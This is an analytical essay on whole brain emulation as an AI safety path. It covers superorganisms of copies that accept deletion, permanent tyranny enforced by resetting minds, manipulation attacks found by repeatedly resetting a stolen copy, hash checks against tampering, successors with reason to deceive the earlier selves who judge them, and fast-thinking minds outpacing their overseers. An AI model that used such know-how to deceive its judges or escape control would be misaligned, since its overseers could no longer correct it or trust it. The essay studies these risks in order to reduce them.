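In his 2010 paper, Shulman argues that copies with shared aims could become more united than any human institution. He calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members will accept deletion for their shared aims. His argument begins with operators testing the loyalties of a saved state, since every copy made from that state begins with the same loyalties.

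The members must also consent to deletion, which is more plausible than it sounds. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not being the same individual. A 2009 survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer took the opposite view. People who think the traveller survives might regard being deleted and replaced with last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking. Others might accept deletion out of duty. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's projects.

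Even a fairly selfish person has a reason to create such a group. Suppose A will be copied into B and C, and cares equally about both as her future selves. By her own standards, she will do best if B and C care about each other, so she has a motive to train them to do so.

Consent does not always prevent exploitation, however. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. Compliance also does not make someone trustworthy, because a person who will do anything for her superiors is safe only if they are.

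Operators can save an emulation when she is fresh and alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might raise output severalfold for tasks of under an hour or so, and he expects competition to favour groups that do it. Anyone choosing people to emulate would then look at their productivity and their views on personal identity, and honesty might count for less.

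Regular resets keep a single overseer from drifting and could do the same for whole institutions. A government could copy tested saved states billions of times to staff its army, police and civil service with people who all hold the same beliefs. There might be as many of these copies as other residents.

Shulman illustrates the military consequences with two powers that both have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90% of the aggressor's inhabitants. Each inhabitant therefore faces a 90% chance of death, which is a strong reason not to attack if they care about their individual survival. But a superorganism can replace its losses by building new hardware with the spoils of war, and its members already accept deletion every day. Shulman thinks an emulation economy might double every few weeks. If each doubling took three weeks,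 the surviving tenth could grow back to full strength in 3.3 doublings, or about ten weeks.

The example depends on the aggressor being certain to win and keeping its saved states. A superorganism that could lose its archives, or the cause its members accept deletion for, would have good reason not to attack. Bostrom and Shulman similarly argue that members of such a group may not fear personal punishment, so governments might have to direct sanctions at the group's goals or at whoever created it. Even then, a group spread across several countries could survive action by any single government.

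These problems can arise even if the original was a good person. Someone with a spotless record may have refused all her life to risk other people's lives because death is permanent. In a society that can replace anyone with a copy made the night before, she no longer has that reason, and nobody knows what she would do without it.

### Permanent tyranny or enforceable treaties

Shulman draws one hopeful conclusion and one frightening one, that a superorganism could create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Dictatorships sometimes fall because the dictator dies or because soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. A regime that ran on saved emulations could restore the dictator and would never have to use a soldier who had begun to doubt. Salamon makes the same point, saying that Big Brother could keep people's goals fixed by restarting them from disk.

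The same police could enforce a liberal constitution, a ban on weapons of mass destruction or rules about experiments on emulated brains. They could also enforce treaties between rivals. States resist foreign inspectors partly because inspectors can spy, but operators would regularly reset the mixed teams that Shulman proposes, so the teams would take no secrets home.

Rivals might instead build an artificial enforcer together, which Bostrom and Shulman call a treaty bot. The side with better engineers could hide a flaw that the other side can't find. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled side design the bot and the more skilled side inspect it, but this fails if the less skilled side can't build one that is capable enough. Emulated inspectors avoid part of the problem, because each side can send copies of people it already trusts. Both sides must still trust the software that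 runs the inspectors, and Shulman proposes an open-source program to protect them from tampering.

If enough superorganisms joined such arrangements, they could form a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-making authority at the highest level. Shulman concludes that emulation makes a singleton easier to create than people might otherwise expect. This raises the danger of a world government with terrible values and lowers the danger of unrestrained competition. He recommends careful selection, testing and cultivation of the early emulations. The advice is sensible, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on the choice of the first people, because a system that can hold values steady for centuries would also preserve a mistake in that choice.

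Resets can't hold values perfectly steady, though, because they also erase what a police officer has learned. She then needs either a briefing that grows longer every year or a new saved state made after further learning, and that learning gives her values another chance to shift. A regime could slow drift greatly this way, but it couldn't keep its officers from changing at all and still have them understand the world they are policing.

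### Hanson's reply

In the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson replies that sharing values does help creatures to coordinate, but that the benefit is smaller and the effort required greater than Shulman thinks. In both biology and human organisations, the parts of a small unit share values much more closely than the parts of a large one. For example, a brain is more united than a family, and a firm is more united than a nation. Hanson thinks Shulman pictures values as a small file that takes almost no space to store in every part of a large mind. If values are instead entangled with everything else a mind learns, they will diverge as its parts adapt to different circumstances, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work.

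Hanson also thinks short-lived copies would hold back innovation. Copies who work at different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that keeps returning to a single central emulation has to use whichever one is best on average, who may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Genetic and cultural evolution have long adapted human minds to strongly loyal teams, so he expects that making people even more loyal would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

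Hanson argues that property, contracts and trade can provide most of the benefits more cheaply. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't yield enough, and they managed without devotion to a collective. Before an emulation copies herself, she could agree that each copy will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay to live. Emulations would need enforceable property rights anyway, to protect them from theft or enslavement by copies of other people, and extending those rights to dealings within a group of copies would cost little more. Hanson concludes that emulation organisations would be at most somewhat larger than today's, and far smaller than a civilisation.

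This is a strong reply to the claim that superorganisms would dominate the economy, but a weaker one to concerns about tyranny. Guarding a building or listening to telephone calls requires little innovation, and a dictator might gladly accept some loss of agility in exchange for loyalty. In addition, Hanson's evidence comes from organisms and institutions that could neither copy an adult mind exactly nor reset it, so it may not apply to groups that can do both.

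A remark added at the end of Hanson's post also brings back the problem of correlated failure. Because training is expensive and copying is cheap, he expects all the workers who do a given range of tasks to be copies of one intensely trained emulation. He thinks this would improve their coordination only slightly. But a country could then have a police force of copies of one officer, even if nobody set out to build a superorganism, and a temptation that corrupted one copy could corrupt the whole force.

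### Stolen and tampered copies

An emulation of a trustworthy person is less reassuring if somebody else can steal it. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tie much of the risk to the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. They expect emulation to be comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights over computing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal.

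An early emulation would be slow to copy and of little use to a thief without enough computing power to run it. A saved state of about 4 petabytes would take 37 days to copy over a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second, and almost four days at ten times that rate. Running it at human speed would then require 10,000 or more H100 chips. As hardware improves, the file will become easier to move and to run, and this protection will disappear.

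A stolen copy starts with the memories and good intentions she had before the theft, but she is now a captive. Bostrom and Shulman write that software piracy could amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. They add that attackers could experiment on exact copies to find psychological weaknesses, perfect an attack, and then use it on every other copy of the same person. Suppose that one manipulative approach in a thousand would win over a particular guard. She built her record of resisting temptation when nobody could reset her and try again, and anyone who approached her might get only one attempt before she reported it. A thief who has a copy of her can try 10,000 approaches, resetting the copy after each, and has a better than 99.99% chance of finding one that works.

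An intruder might also tamper with a copy and leave her at her post, with the same memories and voice. Operators could guard against this with a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a file, which changes if even one bit of the file is altered. Before starting a copy, they would check that her saved state has the same hash as the one they tested. Once she is running, though, her state changes with every step, so a changed hash could mean either an intruder's edit or ordinary experience. To tell which, operators would have to record all her inputs and the random noise in her simulation, rerun her from the saved state, and compare the results. This doubles the computation, and it works only if the intruder hasn't also gained access to the recordings.

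Security also affects how openly researchers should work. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that publishing emulation technology would make it safer if computers can be kept secure, but that openness may be more dangerous if deep insecurity is unavoidable. They tentatively lean towards the first view and favour open scientific methods and open-source code. Open code would let anybody with enough hardware run a stolen brain scan, even if no scans were published.

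They also suggest, with less confidence, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because the initial population of emulations would then be larger. It would also help if that population included many different people, since no single stolen scan would reveal how to manipulate all of them.

### Can the original person vouch for her successor?

So far the copies have been unaltered, apart from those an intruder has edited. When the project itself enlarges or edits an emulation, the original's record counts only as far as her character survives the change. Let p be the chance that the unaltered emulation deserves trust, given her record. Let s be the chance that one alteration leaves her character intact, and let b be the chance that a mind deserves trust after an alteration has disturbed its character. If disturbances are never repaired, the chance that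 she deserves trust after n alterations is

b + (p − b)sⁿ

If p is 95%, b is 50% and s is 80% (values invented for illustration), one alteration lowers trust from 95% to 86%, five lower it to 65%, and ten to 55%. If each change is mild enough that s is 99%, as may be true of small enlargements, ten changes still leave trust at 91%. After many drastic edits, the original person's record hardly matters, and the result depends almost entirely on b, which nobody knows.

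This calculation probably makes enlargement look safer than it is, because it assumes that an intact character is enough to justify trust. Someone who becomes much cleverer has opportunities she never had before. If she never rigged an election, she may have had strong principles, or she may have had no idea how to do it. We can't tell which from her record, even if the enlargement leaves her character exactly as it was.

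The original might help judge altered versions. Bostrom and Shulman propose that earlier saved states of a digital mind should observe the effects of a later modification and then approve or veto it. This avoids relying on a drifted mind to judge its own drift. The earlier self also knows what it privately wanted, including things no colleague ever saw.

The original person would have to judge her altered successor by what it wants and does. Asking about shared memories would prove little, because the successor has all her memories up to the alteration and could use them to imitate her. The original may also want to be convinced. The successor is what she could become, with greater abilities and perhaps a longer life, so vetoing the alteration would take unusual honesty.

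Her approval is also weaker evidence than it seems. At best, she can confirm that the successor still cares about the same things, not that those things were good. If she has always been blind to her own ruthlessness, she won't notice it in a cleverer version of herself. Asking ten of her earlier copies adds almost no evidence, because they share her blind spots. Old friends, former colleagues and a few people who never liked her would be more useful, preferably as emulations who could keep up with the successor.

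After several rounds of improvement, the project would also have to decide which earlier self should judge the new successor. The most recent one would understand the successor best but may already have drifted, while the first has drifted least but may follow little of what the successor says. Giving both a veto would catch more bad changes than relying on either, but it would block some good ones that the first self can't understand.

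Deleting a vetoed successor would kill someone who may have done nothing wrong, and a successor who expects deletion has a strong reason to deceive her judges. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the saved states of early AI systems so that they can receive benefits later, when intense safety measures are no longer needed. The project could store a rejected successor on the same terms. If she believed this promise before being judged, she would have less to lose by being honest.

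## How large a capability lead does each enhancement create?

A project has time to test, veto and store altered minds only if nobody is about to overtake it. But the argument for developing emulations first also depends on the project not being too far ahead, because one of its premises is that an emulation, or the group that runs it, would have a smaller capability lead than a de novo AGI.

### Two kinds of lead

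That claim combines two different leads. Emulations may be ahead of biological people, including the officials and engineers who might have to stop them, and the first group to have emulations may be ahead of rival groups. If every large country acquired fast emulations in the same month, no country would lead the others, but emulations would be ahead of biological people everywhere. A laboratory with the world's only emulation, running at human speed, would lead other laboratories, but the emulation would hardly be ahead of people in general.

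A small lead over people leaves them time to react, and this is the lead Eth's argument addresses when it says that seven billion humans could keep one more human-level mind under control. When the leading group has only a small lead over its rivals, power isn't concentrated in its hands, and the others are strong enough to resist it if it makes a mistake or turns aggressive.

Speed-up and copying enlarge both leads without changing the mind. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* describes how together they could turn a single uploaded brain into a vast population of very fast thinkers that humanity probably could not keep up with.

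### Calculating the lead

In Salamon's arms-race example, a project four years ahead of its rival runs emulations at 1,000 times human speed and gains 4,000 subjective years. At five times human speed, roughly the practical limit on 2026 hardware, it gains

4 years × 5 = 20 years

which is half a career instead of most of recorded history. Shorter leads shrink in proportion.

| Lead over the rival, in clock time | Subjective years at 5 times human speed | Subjective years at 1,000 times |
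|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 20 | 4,000 |
| 1 year | 5 | 1,000 |
| 3 months | 1.25 | 250 |

The number of copies matters as well. The LessWrong author who estimated an emulation's hardware needs in 2026 used a forecast that the world would have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of that year. One percent of them is 400,000, enough for 20 emulations at 20,000 chips each. At five times human speed, they would do about

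20 × 5 = 100

person-years of work a year, as much as a research institute with 100 staff. Over a four-year lead that comes to 400 person-years. A rival with 1,000 biological researchers would do 4,000 in the same time.

On these figures, the project with emulations has less total labour and is ahead only in how long one person can pursue a line of thought. This helps with work in which each step depends on the last, such as developing a new mathematical theory, but not with work that a large staff can divide up. Even a group that controlled every AI chip in the world could run only 2,000 emulations, which would do 10,000 person-years of work a year. The premise that the lead is small therefore holds up well for speed-up and copying in 2026, but because hardware is expensive rather than because of the nature of emulations.

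Owners also have to choose between speeding up an emulation and copying it. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory. Under the 2026 estimate, an emulation needs 20,000 chips, mainly for their memory, so at human speed much of their computing power would be idle. Running the emulation five times faster on those chips would cost little extra, while a second copy would need another 20,000. Most owners would therefore speed up an emulation before copying it, and biological overseers would start to fall behind from the first one.

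### A small lead or a long one

Salamon counts a long lead as a benefit because an arms race encourages developers to sacrifice safety for speed, while a project with thousands of subjective years to work in has time to be careful. That seems to contradict the premise that a small lead is safer. Whether both claims can support the emulation-first case depends on how far ahead the project is in clock time.

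Suppose that designing a safe AGI takes T subjective years of careful work, and that the project is L years ahead of its rivals. It then has to run its emulations at a speed of at least

T ÷ L

times human speed. If the work takes 20 years and the project has a 20-year lead, it needs no speed-up. With a four-year lead it needs a speed of five. With a one-year lead it needs a speed of 20, which is beyond the estimated practical limit. So the closer the race, the faster the emulations must think, and the further they leave biological people behind. Only a project with a long lead in clock time, for instance under a durable international halt to AI development, can have both the time for safety work and overseers who keep up.

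A project in a close race might try to separate thinking from acting. Its emulations could study the problem for 20 subjective years with no outside access, then give biological people a design to build. This would put the emulations far ahead in thought without giving them a lead in power. But their overseers would have to check 20 years of a whole team's work before the rival caught up, and would be under pressure to take much of it on trust.

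A long lead also doesn't guarantee that its owner will use it for safety. A group that could work undisturbed on AGI design for twenty years could equally use that time to develop weapons.

### Slower computers and gradual change

Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. If the first emulation needs a large data centre, its owners cannot add a million more that year, and others have time to respond as the numbers grow. If it arrives after decades more progress in computing, the owners might run thousands from the start. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a ten-year delay would multiply the number of emulations a fixed budget can buy by 2⁵, or 32.

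The date is only a rough guide, though, because an early emulation could still arrive with computing power to spare. Sandberg's model suggests that there may be surplus hardware if neuroscience or scanning is the last technology to arrive, and Sandberg found that these scenarios tend to come earlier than those limited by hardware. A breakthrough in neuroscience may also come suddenly, after society has long dismissed the field, whereas a hardware shortage would leave time for emulations of small animals to give plenty of warning.

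Electricity might be another limit. In most of Sandberg's scenarios, an emulation needs far more energy than a biological brain, and in some it needs more than the world's current electricity production.

The growth of the AI industry has weakened the case for hurrying. In the forecast behind the 2026 estimate, the world's stock of AI chips rises from 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. At that point, 1% of the stock could run 50 emulations. If the stock then doubled every year for ten years, 1% could run about 51,000. Nobody knows whether growth will continue at close to that rate, but if an emulation arrives in the late 2040s, as Schons guesses, much more hardware will probably be available than Eckersley and Sandberg hoped.

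Capability may jump even if hardware is scarce. One participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, argues that technology usually improves in small steps because people design it piece by piece, whereas emulation would in effect steal a finished design. The participant compares this to living near an advanced civilisation that keeps its nanotechnology locked up. People could get better at picking locks for years without gaining any nanotechnology, then suddenly gain it when they opened the door. Another participant replied that there is a continuum between copying a brain in detail and borrowing its principles. If so, some of the benefits would appear earlier, but in the form of neuromorphic AI.

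According to *Superintelligence 27*, the same reading group's summary of a later chapter, Bostrom thinks a slower transition may be easier to control but is more likely to leave several competing powers, which he considers bad. People who fear a single dominant group more than competition would see that outcome as an advantage.

### Hanson and Shulman on the speed of takeoff

In November 2008, Hanson and Shulman argued about how abruptly emulations would change the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. "Foom" means very rapid self-improvement.

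Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to emulate a brain once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail, but he could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought competitors could copy the winner and would be hardly more than a year behind. He expected the first emulations to be too expensive to sell. Engineers would fairly easily make them cheaper by several factors of ten, after which progress would depend on many small improvements. Regulators and customers would take months or years to accept them. The leading nation might come to dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but it could not take over the world.

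This forecast is based on the observation that knowledge leaks. Farmers and industrialists never got very far ahead of their neighbours because the neighbours could copy them, while humans got very far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not.

Shulman replied in comments and in a post of his own, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008). He argued that emulations are different from ploughs and steam engines because they can do the research that improves them. Once an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human engineer costs to employ, the project no longer has to find scarce experts. It only needs more hardware. He described the process with three quantities: the stock of knowledge s, measured in researcher-years; the hardware h; and the efficiency e, the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Efficiency depends on knowledge, so

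ds/dt = h × e(s)

Shulman wrote that steady doubling requires e to depend on s in a very specific way for each amount of hardware, and that ten times as much hardware would produce an immediate explosion.

Under the equation, however, ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times as fast but doesn't change the pattern of growth, which depends on how efficiency responds to knowledge.

| How efficiency e grows with knowledge s | What happens to efficiency over time |
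|---|---|
| As the square root of s | Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before |
| In proportion to s | It doubles at regular intervals |
| Faster than in proportion to s | Each doubling takes less time than the one before |

In the middle case, suppose that efficiency doubles every year, so a rival one year behind is half as efficient as the leader. With ten times the hardware, efficiency doubles about every five weeks, and a one-year lead amounts to ten doublings, making the leader about 1,000 times as efficient. Hanson's estimate of a one-year lead could therefore be right without being very reassuring. The equation favors Shulman's argument in one respect, because it assumes that twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast, whereas a thousand copies of one engineer would often have the same idea.

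Hanson objected that using its own emulations costs a project as much as hiring them would cost a competitor. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $50 an hour to run and could be rented out for $200 an hour. If the project uses her for research, it gives up the $200 that a competitor would have to pay to hire her. Yudkowsky answered that the leader gets its emulations wholesale while everyone else pays retail. Hanson replied that if this were a large advantage, ordinary firms would combine into giant cooperatives to buy from themselves, but real conglomerates are usually less efficient than smaller firms. The economist James Miller added that a lagging firm with good prospects could borrow all the money it needed.

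Hanson and Miller are right if the leader sells its emulations. Shulman doubted that it would, because a sale would risk giving away the secret and would lower the price. If the leader keeps its emulated engineers to itself, competitors can use borrowed money only to hire more human engineers. Shulman also expected fewer leaks, because a project staffed by copies of a few loyal people would have fewer potential spies. The Soviet Union obtained atomic secrets from the Manhattan Project partly because some of the project's scientists supported communism. Hanson pointed out that even twins fight, and thought commercial projects would choose people for their sanity and earning power instead of their loyalty.

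Shulman thought that any American or Chinese president who understood what was happening would nationalise the emulation project, and could then give it a large share of the country's computers, enough for many millions of copies. A private project might get hardware secretly by selling books and games made by its emulations or by approaching a few dozen billionaires. Hanson answered that emulation was no more likely to cause war than any other technology that lowers costs, and that wars often start because people expect them. Shulman said he would rather have treaties backed by inspection than trust the motives of whoever was ahead.

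The 2026 cost estimate supports Hanson on the early stage of the process. Shulman's feedback starts only when emulations are cheaper than skilled people. With a machine that rents for about $40,000 an hour, an hour of emulated work costs $40,000 at human speed and $8,000 at five times human speed, while a senior professional charges about $200. Until costs fall by a factor of 40 to 200, the project would do better to hire people.

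If engineers can reduce costs as easily as Hanson expected, they would close that gap fairly quickly, and Shulman's argument would begin to apply. But Hanson's savings come from emulating the brain less exactly, and the larger ones, such as pruning synapses or simplifying neurons, can be edits. The emulations in a rapid takeoff would probably be altered, so less of the original evidence about their values and character would apply to them.

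### A lead in quality of thought

Enlargement and architectural edits could create another kind of lead, by producing ideas that an ordinary person would not reach in any amount of time. Having more people cannot always make up for this. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people in a single game, though they had a day to vote on each of their moves.

A lead in quality of thought is much harder to estimate because quality has no natural unit. Doubling an emulation's speed doubles its subjective time, but nobody knows what doubling its cortex would do. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and human achievements exceed those of chimpanzees by far more than a factor of three. Much of that difference comes from culture, though, since people build on one another's discoveries. An enlarged emulation would start with all of human culture,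 but so do ordinary people, so its lead over them might be much smaller than their lead over chimpanzees. It might also find uses for that culture that nobody else could.

The extra hardware is easier to calculate. Doubling all of a brain's neurons and synapses would double the memory it needs, so the 400,000 chips that run 20 ordinary emulations would run only ten enlarged ones. To justify the hardware, each enlarged emulation would have to be worth more than two ordinary researchers. It might not be for routine engineering, but it would be worth almost any number of ordinary researchers for a discovery that none of them could make.

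An edit might need no extra hardware. Salamon points out that if engineers found a working edit by trying random variations, they could copy it instantly to all their hardware. A project might therefore make no progress for years and then improve its entire workforce overnight. In his exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that anyone able to make emulations a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane would also be able to upgrade them. If he is right, a lead in quality would follow soon after emulations became cheap.

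It would also weaken Hanson's argument that leaks keep leads short. Competitors who obtained an enlarged emulation's research notes might be unable to understand them, much as chimpanzees could not learn farming by watching farmers. They would then have to steal the emulation itself or the method of making one.

Enhancement also weakens one of Bostrom's reasons to hope for a slower transition. *Superintelligence 27* suggests that emulations may be inefficient enough to leave less spare hardware, or that they may be faster and more numerous than people but not much better at thinking. The second reason no longer holds once someone succeeds in enlarging or editing them.

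### The second transition

Even if emulations arrive safely, emulated researchers can go on to build de novo AGI. In Bostrom's terms, the world would then face a second transition, and its risks have to be added to those of the first. Let g₀ be the chance of a good outcome if people build AGI directly, g₁ the chance that the emulation transition goes well, and g₂ the chance that AGI then goes well in a world with emulations. Reaching emulation first is safer only if

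g₁ × g₂ > g₀

Participants in the 2011 workshop put g₀ at roughly 14%. If g₁ is 90%, a figure chosen for illustration, g₂ must exceed 15.6%. With the same g₁, someone who puts g₀ at 90% would need g₂ to exceed 100%, which is impossible. Developing emulation first therefore appeals mainly to people who expect AGI to go badly otherwise, and *Superintelligence 27* lists pessimism about human control of AI among the reasons to promote emulation.

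The summary also gives Bostrom's reasons for thinking that AGI would be safer to build in a world that already has emulations. The emulations would be fast and numerous, so the new AI's growth would seem less explosive to them. If an AI took one clock month to go from human ability to far beyond it, emulations running at five times human speed would have five subjective months to respond, and those running at 1,000 times human speed would have 83 subjective years. A smaller difference in intelligence between the AI and its controllers should make control easier. Emulations cleverer than biological people might also be better at solving the control problem. The leading group would also have a longer lead in which to develop AI with little disturbance from rivals.

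All of these advantages depend on speed-up, copying, enlargement or edits. The same enhancements that make the second transition safer also enlarge the leads in the first. A fair estimate must therefore use the same emulations for g₁ and g₂, rather than assume a single human-speed emulation when judging the safety of the first transition and thousands of fast, brilliant ones when judging the second. Bostrom concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk from the first transition but that its effect on the total risk is unclear.

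### If designed AI arrives first

AGI may arrive before emulations. The LessWrong author who made the 2026 estimate expects this, and expects emulations to be hopelessly outclassed by AGI. Even the AI systems of 2026 are far cheaper than emulations would be.

| Comparison | Emulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of skilled work | $8,000 to $40,000 | About $200 for a senior professional |
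| A 2,000-word memo | Around $100,000, for several hours at human speed | 3 to 9 cents for a language model |
| What 20,000 H100s can run | One emulation | 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model |

The author acknowledges that the comparisons are not exact. An expert's memo may be better than a language model's, and future models may need so many chips that only about 200 copies would fit on the same hardware. But the gaps range from about 40-fold to a million-fold, and the author doesn't expect enhancement to close them. Much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with abstract thought, but a faithful copy must reproduce it, while engineers designing an AI can leave it out.

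If this is right, emulations would have a smaller capability lead than AGI because they would have no lead at all. The premise would be true but would lose most of its value. A small lead was supposed to make the most powerful minds easier to contain, and those would be designed minds rather than emulations.

Salamon raised one possibility in which emulations could arrive late and still matter. A partially controlled AGI might help people to build emulations, which would then design a more sophisticated AGI. AI development would have to pause between the two steps. Suppose emulations take 12 months to build with AI's help, and the pause has a 1 in 12 chance of collapsing each month. The chance that it lasts long enough is

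(11/12)¹² ≈ 35%

and the emulations would still need time to do their work. The existing AI systems would also remain cheaper throughout the pause, so nobody would run emulations for ordinary research. The LessWrong author argues that any value they had would have to come from needing a particular person, with her own values and way of thinking things through. Twenty emulations might be enough for that job, but enlarging or editing them could damage the very qualities that made them worth running.

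## Where proponents and critics say enhancement should stop

If an emulation is worth running because she is a particular person, changing her enough removes that reason, so someone has to decide where to stop. No writer on emulation has worked out a detailed rule, and most of the published views are brief remarks in arguments about something else. These views range from avoiding every edit to letting an emulation redesign herself, and one critic thinks even an unaltered emulation offers too little safety to be worth the trouble.

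### No edits at all

Salamon comes closest to ruling edits out. In her 2011 talk she said that emulated researchers could in principle enhance their own thinking by altering their brains, but warned that once editing starts, "the brains can become inhuman fast". She didn't propose a ban, but one would fit her argument well, because the advantages she claims for emulation come mostly from speed, copying and repeated testing, none of which requires an edit. The plan discussed in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* likewise aims to run AI safety researchers faster, rather than make them more productive in some other way.

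The main reason to ban edits is that, after one, a person's record no longer describes the brain that is running. A ban also sets the same clear limit for everyone, and inspectors could check part of it. People differ mostly in their wiring, while the rules by which neurons and synapses change are much the same in everyone, so inspectors could compare the software for those rules with an approved version. Edits to someone's connections would be harder to detect, because learning also changes them.

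A ban on edits would also rule out most of the possible speedup, because running an emulation much faster than five times human speed on 2026 hardware would probably require edits such as pruning synapses. If memory is scarce enough, a strict ban could prevent the first emulation from running. A workable ban would have to allow changes whose effects are smaller than the brain's random noise. Somebody would then have to measure those effects over years of learning, which is much harder than measuring them over a few seconds.

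### A few modest edits

The LessWrong post on evolutionary search among emulated brains accepts some value drift, as long as the search stops early or proceeds in slow steps. Its author thinks it would be safer if governments heavily regulated the technology or a monopoly owned it, to ensure that everyone shows this restraint. The author compares this to the dispute over whether AI research should be open, and expects disagreement from people who worry more about malicious actors than about accidents. Their objection would have merit, because a monopoly on cleverer minds protects the world only if its owner has good intentions.

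A stricter version of this position would keep every emulation within the range of existing humans. Engineers could improve someone's memory, but not beyond the best on record, so that evidence about people with excellent memories would still be relevant to her.

One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested enhancing people before the scan, by selecting embryos for genes linked to intelligence. These people would have lived with their brains from birth, and others would know what they were like by the time they were adults. The method should also produce far fewer broken minds than random changes to an adult brain. Since human emulation may be decades away, the embryos would have time to grow up. The post's author agreed that the risks would typically be much lower, but expected smaller gains too. The commenter worried that cleverer people might not be more reflective, and that raising ability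 alone could increase the danger.

Keeping each trait within the human range doesn't keep the whole mind there. Suppose engineers raise n unrelated traits to the level of the top 1% of people. The share of people who naturally match the result is

0.01ⁿ

For two traits this is 1 in 10,000, or about 800,000 people alive today. For five it is 1 in 10 billion, so there is probably nobody alive to compare her with. Many real traits are correlated, which makes the true figures less extreme, but enough modest edits would still produce a mind that no human resembles.

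Robin Hanson also expects only modest changes, though he is forecasting, not recommending a limit. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) says the "upload era" will end once people understand the brain well enough to modify it substantially, perhaps by merging copies or splitting off parts of minds, and that many of his predictions may no longer apply after that. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes this point is still to come, so engineers cannot usefully reorganise an emulated brain "beyond a limited set of tweaks".

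That set may be large. Hanson expects wages to fall close to the cost of hardware by the time 1,000 useful tweaks are available. If engineers can combine them freely, 1,000 tweaks make 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million groups of three. A laboratory could test every tweak separately and still know very little about minds that combine several of them.

The hardest part of allowing modest edits is stopping. Each new edit looks as small as the last, and the people who benefited from the previous one will be well placed to argue for it. A badly written rule makes this worse. If regulators let a project enlarge an emulation's cortex by 2% over its current size, then after 50 rounds the cortex will be

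1.02⁵⁰ ≈ 2.7

times its original size, and nobody will have broken the rule. Regulators would have to measure every change against the original person.

### Self-modification with safeguards

The Effective Altruism Forum post on net harm takes the most permissive view. It opposes emulation research because of what AI developers could do with partial results, but if a true human emulation existed anyway, it would allow the emulated person to modify herself. The post calls this pretty risky, because she might damage her values by accident, or keep them and be corrupted by her new power. But it says self-modification could probably be done well with safeguards, and that the danger from AGI may make it well worth the risk.

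Whether it is worth the risk depends on how large that danger is. Let d be the chance of catastrophe from AGI if the emulated person leaves herself alone. Let a be the chance that her self-modification causes a catastrophe, and suppose that if it doesn't, she can remove half of the danger from AGI. Modifying herself lowers the total risk only if

a + (1 − a) × d/2 < d

If d is 80%, self-modification is worth trying even when a is as high as 66%. If d is 10%, a must be below about 5%.

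Emulations are likely to arrive before AGI only if an international agreement halts AI development, which complicates the argument for self-modification. While the halt holds, AGI poses much less danger, so an emulated person can justify much less risk to her own mind. If the halt is about to collapse, the danger is high again and the case for self-modification is strongest, but she has little time to set up safeguards.

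The net-harm post doesn't specify the safeguards. In a footnote to *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) suggests a "safety pact", much like the veto for earlier selves that he later proposed with Shulman. Agents whom the person trusts, such as a copy of herself, could reverse a change within an agreed period. The length of that period is hard to choose. A copy whose authority lasts one year cannot undo a change whose effects take ten years to show, while a permanent right of reversal would leave the modified person subject to an earlier self who may no longer understand her.

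Eth relies more on the emulations' own caution. Each modification would carry a risk of value drift, but he presumes that emulations would avoid turning themselves into agents they didn't want to become. He also hopes that a well-coordinated group of them from diverse cultures would begin to embody what Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together. Eth is probably right that most emulated people would want to keep their values, but that doesn't mean they would know how. Someone who alters her own brain by trial and error may learn what a change does only after it has affected her judgement.

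Yudkowsky set no limit on enhancement. In 2008, he questioned the assumption that enhancing humans would be easier or safer than designing a friendly AI, but said he was not strongly confident in the opposite view either.

### Doubts about the unaltered emulation

The 2026 hardware estimate argues that the safety case is weak even before any enhancement. A project that tried to build an aligned superintelligence by gradually improving an emulation would need everyone else to stop improving designed AI, even though designed AI would be more capable and easier to improve. The paper describes such a halt as unlikely without a global moratorium.

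The same author considers a more modest use that needs no enhancement, but is sceptical of this too. Researchers could study one emulation as a specimen of human values to learn how to align designed AI. However, language models trained on human writing already contain a detailed picture of human values, and psychologists can interview living people, whereas scanning kills a person by destroying the brain. One emulation might also be unrepresentative, so researchers would have to scan more people. The most important question for the long term is what someone would come to value after many years of reflection. This is also the hardest question to answer with an emulation, because the emulation would need accurate learning rules and would have to run for a long time.

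The author gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if they are, a 10% chance that international politics would permit a moratorium. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance that emulations matter. Both 10% figures are deliberately rough.

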